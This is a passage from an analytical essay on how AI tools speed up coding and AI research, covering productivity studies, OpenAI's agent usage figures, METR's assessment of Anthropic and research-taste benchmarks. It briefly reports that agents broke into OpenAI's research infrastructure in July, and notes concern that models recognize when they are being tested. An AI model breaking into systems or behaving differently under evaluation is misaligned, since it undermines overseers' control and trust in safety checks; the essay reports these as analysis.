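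The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates of the average effect of adoption run from about 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower ones is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The term for accumulated use may also reflect reverse causation, since people who produce more code for other reasons will accumulate more AI-written lines. On the other hand, the month term absorbs anything that affected everyone at once, so the 1.46 leaves out any gain from a better model that helped the whole company in the same month.

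The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have gamed the public target by splitting work into smaller pull requests, which would have been easy. Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase probably reflects real work, although larger pull requests could also mean wordier code. None of these checks measured the value of the added code. The gain was also concentrated in repositories created since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by 44 percent, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

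The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

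Less human review might have let more faulty code through. He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, and found that their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers also did not open bug fixes more often than new features. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert only the faults they notice, and neither measure captures whether working code will be hard to change later.

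He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is still only a step toward a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, measures output at six points between a line of code and a release, which is a version of the software packaged for users. It combines public activity on GitHub, where many developers store their code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers.

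The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and submit a pull request. It matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who never did but was similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Using the earlier year made it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected. The study then compared the two developers' weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, each relative to their own average beforehand.

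The table gives the increases, with standard errors in parentheses for the two tools whose effect on releases they could measure.

| What they counted | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, model's prediction | Interactive agents | All three tools together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% (18) | – | 741% (19) | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% (5) | 54% | 187% (4) | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% (3) | 30% | 109% (3) | 180% |
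| Pull requests | 11% (3) | 19% | 65% (2) | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% (2) | 13% | 26% (1) | 50% |
| Releases | 10% (4) | 9% | 20% (3) | 30% |

Two people could therefore report gains of 17-fold and 30 percent from the same tools. The last column needs careful reading because it adds up the effects for different groups of adopters, some from 2022 and others from 2025. For example, the 180 percent for commits combines 36 percent for autocomplete, 109 percent for interactive agents and 34 percent for autonomous agents.

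The third column comes from a simple model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort that doesn't change. If the earlier stage grows by a factor A, the next one grows by

[0.75·A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, and the weight of 0.75 sets how strongly each stage depends on the one before. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times the old level, for which the formula gives 1.54 times as many changed files. Applying the formula to 1.54 gives 1.30 times as many commits, and repeating it through the remaining stages gives 1.09 times as many releases. In this model, even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases to only 1.09 times the old level.

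Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. They fitted its two parameters to five data points, and it assumes that developers don't spend the time they save on review or release work. It also underpredicts the effect of interactive agents on files, commits and pull requests. This would make sense if those agents help directly with later steps, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer. The bottleneck may therefore be moving closer to the end user as the tools improve.

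The percentages are also averages over developers, and going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers but by 62 percent among the most active. The figures for releases cover only the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. Among them, Claude Code users released 29 percent more, while the change was close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent.

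Nobody assigned the tools at random, and people may adopt one just as they start a busy period. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI. Commits by Docker adopters settled 23 percent above their old level, compared with 109 percent for interactive agents, so busy periods can't explain most of the AI effect on commits. The comparison is less reassuring for releases, where the AI effect is much smaller.

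They also looked at whether people used the additional software. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The number of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also grew, but total downloads did not. The new apps may be less useful, or people may have limited time to find and try them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

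### Code per engineer at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are much larger than any of these, and they measure the beginning of the process, in lines of code. The company divides the number of lines added to its codebase each day by the number of people who contributed any code in the past twelve months. This number stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, before the eightfold rise that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in October 2026 in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*.

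Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so its engineers have less reason to pad the count than developers with a public target. But they can still produce code of little value, because a line that takes almost no effort to write needs to be only slightly useful to seem worth adding.

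Some of the extra code has been very useful. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been worth less than four years of an engineer's time, since nobody had chosen to spend that time on them before. Anthropic also reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

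Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely depended on σ, the measure of how well code substitutes for other work, but only because the increase was close to eightfold. The increase is now 45-fold, and the same formula gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12.2 if σ is 2. The estimate therefore depends on the value of σ, which Anthropic has not measured publicly.

### The gain from activity to product

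Measured gains are smaller the closer the measure is to the finished product. The best evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who applied one method at every stage. Comparing Anthropic's lines of code with another company's pull requests is much less informative, since the people, tools and dates all differ. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern within one company. At April 2026 usage levels, AI users changed about 2.2 times as many lines as before and opened about 1.8 times as many pull requests.

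The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognizes AI-written code to analyze the work of about 160,000 developers on GitHub. It estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that developers' quarterly output had risen by 3.6 percent as a result. If AI writes a function that the developer would have written almost as quickly, the share rises but output barely changes.

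The gain might shrink along the way for at least two reasons. If useful code is waiting for review, testing or release, speeding up those steps will turn more of it into products. If the extra code is wordy or meets little need, faster review will mostly deliver more code like it. The company that He and colleagues studied shows that automated review can keep pull requests moving, but they had no measure of what its customers gained. The app store results suggest that some of the loss happens for the second reason, since those apps had passed every earlier stage and most still found few users.

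The 30 percent gain in releases is not an upper limit, because it covers developers who adopted their tools by the end of 2025 and leaves out any effect of autonomous agents on releases. It also doesn't carry over directly to safety research, which produces conclusions rather than apps and includes work, especially conceptual work, that involves little code. In an empirical project, most of the code exists to run experiments, so a gain could next shrink at the experiment stage.

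## Running experiments: from more runs to faster progress

Besides writing code, running an experiment requires building the environment (the simulated tasks on which a model is trained and scored), launching the run, watching it for crashes and collecting the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of this other work agents now do. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, so outsiders can compare the growth in activity with the speedup in progress for that one company.

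### More experiments at OpenAI

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says its researchers were using Codex, its coding agent, more than before, but also that its computing power had grown a lot. More computing power would let people run more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI has not separated the two effects.

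The number of experiments per person peaked in a month when researchers had limited access to Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it uses for training and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it put further restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and researchers used most of the freed capacity on other models. The count of experiments doesn't reflect this, because a small trial run counts as much as a run on Astra.

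OpenAI also measures how long agents run, in agent-workdays of eight hours. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this equals 24.8 hours of running time and includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. If ten subagents each spend an hour on a search that finds nothing useful, they add 1.25 agent-workdays. In OpenAI's November figures, the number was 5.7 per researcher, up from 0.5, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

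Changes in how researchers get technical help are better evidence of time saved. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead. A researcher who can get an answer from an agent instead of waiting for office hours can restart the experiment sooner.

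### Which parts of an experiment agents can do alone

Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI also found large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
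| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running a trained model and delivering its answers) | 25% |

These rates are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder tasks that take a person just as long, the rates understate how much the agents have improved.

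An experiment needs several of these tasks to go right. If it requires a new environment, a launch and monitoring, and agents succeed at each independently at the rates in the table, they would complete all three alone in about 8 percent of cases (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). Most of the other experiments would still happen, but a person would have to fix something. Agents that are good at monitoring can still save a lot of time, since they can catch a crash at midnight that a person wouldn't notice until morning.

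OpenAI's researchers have found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A crash delays a team by a few hours, but if an agent loads the wrong version of a model, the run finishes with a plausible score, and the team may spend weeks building on it. The same researchers said agents had cut the time needed to test some experimental tools from several days to one day, so the gain can be large even after some time spent checking.

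### Faster training code

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast as the original. Tom's Hardware reported that the unreleased Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast.

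The comparison is useful because the test stayed the same while the models changed. But the 52 means only that the finished program ran 52 times as fast as its starting version. It doesn't measure how fast the agent works compared with a person, or how much research as a whole speeds up. The result also depends on how inefficient the starting program was. If a lab's training code already runs at half the speed its hardware allows, even a perfect agent can at most double that speed.

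If training code can be made faster, experiments take less time to run, which faster coding alone doesn't achieve. In the earlier example, making coding ten times faster cut a 100-day project to 55 days, 20 of which were spent running experiments. If an agent also doubled the speed of the training code, the runs would take 10 days and the whole project 45. The team could instead spend the same 20 days running twice as many experiments, but this would help only if it had more experiments worth running.

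Making code faster is also an outcome-gradable problem. The agent can time each version, keep the fastest and try again hundreds of times without asking anyone. Much of what a lab does to improve its models can be scored in a similar way, and METR was able to track this kind of ability at Anthropic.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, staff surveys, counts of code, and figures on spending on agents. METR staff also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

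The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The index combines many benchmarks, so it can track progress over several years even as older tests become too easy for newer models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

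Drawing partly on unpublished evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

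METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but is very unsure of this number. The simplest reading is that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025. But Luisa Rodriguez of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarizing METR's findings, says these factors can't explain why it has lasted. The index also began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

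One of Anthropic's researchers said that colleagues had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which ones worked. When each trial takes a week of a researcher's time, they have to guess which idea to test. If trials take much less of their time, they can also test ideas they would otherwise have dropped, and sometimes one of those turns out to be good.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR wrote about 100 pages and was free to publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says much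 of the redacted evidence is open to several interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. This affects the 80 percent figure more than the 1.9 figure, because the public can at least see the index behind the 1.9.

METR's result does not seem to simply reflect what it expected to find. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher behind the rule of thumb for labor and compute, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two.

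The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than the models before it, and larger runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, Ord estimates the pace at about 1.4 times the old one, which is below METR's confidence interval but within its wider range. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of a linear trend, and Ord doubts that the trend is linear. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. This makes the disagreement hard for outsiders to settle.

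Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The signs of acceleration are weaker at OpenAI. Its own version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two periods overlap and the indices differ, so the ratio of these rates would not be comparable to METR's acceleration figure. OpenAI says that its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) improved much faster in 2026. But it attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

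### How much staff think AI helps

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company.

| Date | Whose estimate | How much more productive with AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heaviest users at Anthropic | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff | About 4 times |
| Mid-2026, with Mythos 5 | Anthropic staff | About 6 times |
| October 2026, with the newest internal model | Anthropic staff | About 12 times |

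The November numbers come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which wunan discussed on the forum LessWrong. AI Futures Project gives the spring figure as a geometric mean. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it was double what staff had said a few months before.

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and making individuals more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR had already criticized an earlier survey that Anthropic used in a risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at such estimates. Respondents may also be thinking of tasks they would never have done without AI. The direction of the answers is more informative than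 their size, since staff gave higher numbers for each new model and METR's other evidence also suggests faster progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a literal fourfold gain in productivity would mean. AI assistance would have to help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood, which does AI safety research, considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help that much.

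The technical workers in METR's survey gave lower numbers. On questions with the same wording, they estimated 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with each other. But METR's first trial found a slowdown in the period the 1.3 refers to, which is a reason to treat the 2 with caution. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

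OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team of 60 with the agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person worth about 1.7 people. That figure is far below 12, even though it also comes from heavy users at a leading company. Some respondents may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, which would lower their answers. But people know roughly what losing four colleagues out of ten would do to a project, so this question may be easier to answer well than one about an abstract multiplier.

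### What limits the gain

Computing power limits how many of the extra experiments can run. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, other projects took up about 85 percent of the freed computing capacity within a week, which suggests that researchers already had other experiments they wanted to run. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A shortage of compute can also slow progress without stopping it.

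Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives a sense of the size of this effect. With the same compute for experiments, making every researcher 12 times as productive speeds up research by 12^0.55, or 3.9 times. But a model's index score also rises because the company trains on more computing power, and METR found that this growth had not accelerated. If half of the old rise came from larger training runs and half from research, the new pace would be

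0.5 + 0.5 × 3.9 ≈ 2.5 times the old pace

An uplift of 4 would give 1.6 in the same way, and an uplift of 6 would give 1.8. The split into halves is only an assumption, but all three results fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so METR's result is consistent with very different estimates of how much AI helps each researcher. A pace of about 2 therefore neither confirms the staff polls nor rules them out.

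More runs also don't help much if agents use them badly. A team based at Princeton gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credit and compute, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The team reports in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents dropped promising directions after testing them on poor or artificial data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for calling AI models unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved the papers. With only two cases, and reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers, the study can't show how often this happens. But it is a useful comparison with the training-code test, where a bad choice shows up at once as a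 slower program.

This difference also affects how far METR's estimate applies. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR is less sure that abilities on broader, less well-defined tasks have accelerated as much. Companies can train models directly on checkable tasks, so performance on them may improve faster than performance on other tasks. The index can also miss progress. METR notes that improvement in mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

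### What is known about safety research

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models become more capable. Neither its assessment nor OpenAI's two reports give a comparable figure for safety research. The companies have mostly published counts of the resources that go into that research.

At OpenAI, documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI hired new people and moved existing researchers to this work, and growth sped up after the security incident in July. This is a substantial change in priorities, but the figure doesn't measure how much safety research each workweek produces. Understanding will grow by less than 77 percent if newcomers need training or work on the same few problems.

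Safety research uses roughly 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute. Whether this slows the research depends on the project. The honesty project's 163 half-hour training runs add up to about 82 hours, or three and a half days on a single graphics processor, not counting the computing power that the agents used to think up and write the methods. A company could run hundreds of such projects without noticeably reducing the compute available for other work. Studying how a frontier model behaves throughout its training takes far more compute, and a 6 percent share could limit that work. Doubling the share to 12 percent would take about one sixteenth of the compute that other research now uses.

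A safety index built like AECI would be hard to interpret. A model that scores higher on a safety benchmark may be behaving better or may have learned to recognize the test, whereas a higher score on a coding benchmark usually means the model has become better at coding. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Results like those of the honesty project do measure output, but only on one problem at a time.

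Pachocki also thinks that AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably won't speed them up as much as it could speed up pretraining. This is an informed forecast, not a measurement, though the structure of the work gives it some support. Agents can test thousands of changes to pretraining against a single score, how well the model predicts text, while safety researchers often have to decide what to measure before more runs are useful.

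## Choosing problems, generating ideas and interpreting results

Deciding what to measure is part of the judgment that took 30 days of the 100-day project, 10 at the start and 20 at the end. Since late 2025, several groups have tested how well AI models make such decisions. The best models now match or beat experts at choosing experiments when a score shows how each one went. They do much worse at choosing between research proposals. People still supply most of the main ideas at OpenAI, and models make basic mistakes when they interpret results.

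### Choosing a problem

A good problem is one that a team can realistically solve and whose solution would change what other researchers do. Nobody finds out how rejected projects would have gone, so a test of problem choice needs a substitute for the right answer. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong forum post, used the speed at which papers gain citations. Models predicted it poorly, but the team suspected that citations were a flawed substitute. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores, although a sound method can still answer a question that doesn't matter.

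In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for empirical safety projects. Four safety researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal.

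After the discussion, agreement reached 68 percent on preferences researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on those pairs was 77 percent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice in 60 percent of those pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 percent, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals address the same question, models may give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

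People have an advantage on this test because their preferences count as the right answer. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Models don't yet share the taste of experienced safety researchers, but it would take years of completed projects to show how good that taste is. The 53 percent agreement before discussion is a reason not to assume it is very good.

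### Choosing the next experiment

Once a team has chosen a problem, a good experiment is one that teaches the team a lot for the time and computing power it takes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a benchmark that fixes the problem in advance and measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data, but they published one they had decided not to use. In this task, the researcher is given about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how badly the model predicts clean text, averaged over the nine languages, so Zulu counts as much as Mandarin.

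The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. If each language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million, the Zulu text has to appear between four and five times. The researcher has to decide whether so much repetition helps, whether to remove spam first, and which of these questions to test with a limited number of training runs. A researcher with good taste might learn as much from three runs as another would from ten.

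The eight tasks in the benchmark cover choosing training data, training language models, modeling human preferences and other parts of AI research. They also include aligning models against adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, so the benchmark overlaps somewhat with safety research.

Jaffe and Sherburn separate taste from coding by dividing the work between two roles. The Researcher, which is the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code. An AI monitor checks each description before it reaches the Coder, so that the Coder doesn't have to make research decisions. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor, within a 120-hour limit. Experiments run one at a time, and a model's thinking time doesn't count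 toward the 40 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature. The experts then used the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

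The result is a compute multiplier. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. In general,

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed

where both times are for reaching the final score of whichever did worse. Each model makes six attempts at each task, and a geometric mean combines the results. A multiplier of 2 is worth as much as a processor that runs twice as fast. It isn't equivalent to having two processors, because a second processor allows more experiments at once but no extra rounds of learning from their results.

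A model that beats the expert's final score would get no credit in this formula for how far it went beyond that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, and convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline. They tested 20 models, including these four:

| Model | Compute multiplier (expert = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
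|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert, at an average cost of $282 a run compared with $9,123. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring every model on the other seven hardly changes their results. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another.

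Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's number. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. But what models achieve in the full 40 hours, relative to the expert, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because improvements become harder to find, so a model that matches the expert after 17 hours may gain little in the remaining 23. The 3-month trend matters to a lab that wants expert-level results sooner, while the 14.6-month trend is a better guide for a lab that needs to go beyond them.

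TasteVal also gives the Researcher a clear score to aim at, which real projects often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had known how they would be scored.

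Without a score, Opus 5.0 often built its own tests from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. The honesty project's team had to make the same kind of decision when it chose its benchmarks.

Predicting results is probably not the main reason for the models' better choices. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. They measured the errors relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Always guessing that the score would stay the same gives an average error of 0.61, and chance variation in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed half of that gap, but progress has been slow and steady since GPT-4 Turbo, with no jump in late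 2025. On the current trend, models would not close 90 percent of the gap until 2030.

More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

The benchmark leaves out much of research taste. Nobody has to decide whether the problem is worth solving, experiments fit on one processor, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little randomness. Frontier AI research uses far more computing power and requires people and agents to coordinate their work. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that these differences could make AI look better than it would in a real project.

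### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested Claude models on similar decisions from its researchers' own work. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments, one per session, when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

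Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64 percent. Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had gone wrong, so these results don't mean that Mythos Preview makes better decisions than the company's researchers.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 such decisions, of which 90 are good and 10 send the work off course. A model that decides well only 60 percent of the time will do better than the researcher on about six of the ten bad ones, and so score 60 percent if tested on those alone. Over all 100 decisions, though, the model would choose well about 60 times and the researcher 90 times. A fair comparison would also include decisions that the researcher got right and the model might have got wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison, and uses the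 researchers' choices as a fixed standard for comparing models with each other.

The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is harder to dismiss, since every model faced the same moments. But it amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129, and sampling alone gives each percentage a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The comparison was also uneven, because the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, while nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. Newer models may also write plans that sound more convincing to the judge, which is itself a Claude model. Anthropic could learn how much of the improvement comes from better decisions by having people judge some of the steps without knowing who proposed them, or by carrying out both steps.

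### Generating ideas

A good research idea has some chance of working and is one the team wouldn't otherwise have tried. Models could produce plausible proposals before they could judge them well. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human researchers propose machine learning projects on seven topics, including safety. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that the model's proposals were competitive with the human ones, but its evaluations of proposals were less convincing.

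At OpenAI, most of the main ideas still come from people. In interviews for the company's November 2026 report, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on safety monitoring and on post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves) credited people with every idea they named for both models.

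This difference may be because pretraining has a clear score to check suggestions against, which safety research often lacks. But other explanations are possible. The interviews depend on memory and on what each person considers a main idea, and people may give themselves too much credit. Some ideas in a model released in November may also date from months earlier, when agents were weaker. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

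Researchers valued the agents despite giving them little credit for ideas. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Some still complained that agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that someone had to review closely before scaling it up.

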